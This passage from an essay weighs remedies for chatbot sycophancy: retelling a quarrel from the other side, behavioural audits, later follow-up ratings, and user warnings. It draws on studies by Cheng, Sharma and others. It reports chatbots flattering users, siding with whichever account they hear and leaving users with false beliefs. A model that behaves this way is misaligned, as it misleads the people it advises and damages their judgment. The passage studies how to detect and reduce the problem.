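The remedies that best withstand this objection let the user judge for herself but give her more evidence. A simple one follows from the example about movies. Someone who asks for advice about a quarrel could describe it again in a new chat from the other person's point of view. If the chatbot takes her side the first time and the other person's side the second time, she has reason to suspect that it sides with whichever account it is given, which she couldn't have learned from either answer alone.

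Researchers can also measure behavior alongside ratings. Cheng and colleagues propose that regulators require audits before release that measure behavior such as how often a model endorses what users have done. Their own experiments support this approach, because flattery had an effect that was visible in the messages participants wrote but not in the quality ratings. Behavior also needs interpretation, since fewer apologies are a bad sign only if an apology was due.

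Another remedy is to ask users again later. Sharma and colleagues suggest training on long-term outcomes instead of immediate satisfaction, and having chatbots check in with users from time to time. They didn't test either idea, but the low ratings from people who regretted sending the AI's messages suggest that a later rating would catch some harms that an immediate one misses. It would miss others, since most users who had adopted false beliefs went on believing them. Later ratings also depend on luck, because sound advice to apologize may look bad if the other person reacts badly.

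A useful follow-up would therefore show the user the original conversation and ask whether the advice was reasonable given what she knew at the time. It should include people who have stopped using the chatbot, because they may be the most dissatisfied. Researchers could also record what users care about before the first conversation, so that they can notice later changes in those values and ask users whether they welcomed them.

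Warnings look less promising. In the third experiment by Cheng and colleagues, people trusted a reply less if they thought an AI had written it, but flattery influenced them just as much. DiGiuseppe and Robison's warning did make people more resistant to a chatbot, but that chatbot was giving them the consensus view of economists. A warning that makes people doubt everything a chatbot says protects them from bad advice, but it also makes them less likely to accept good advice.
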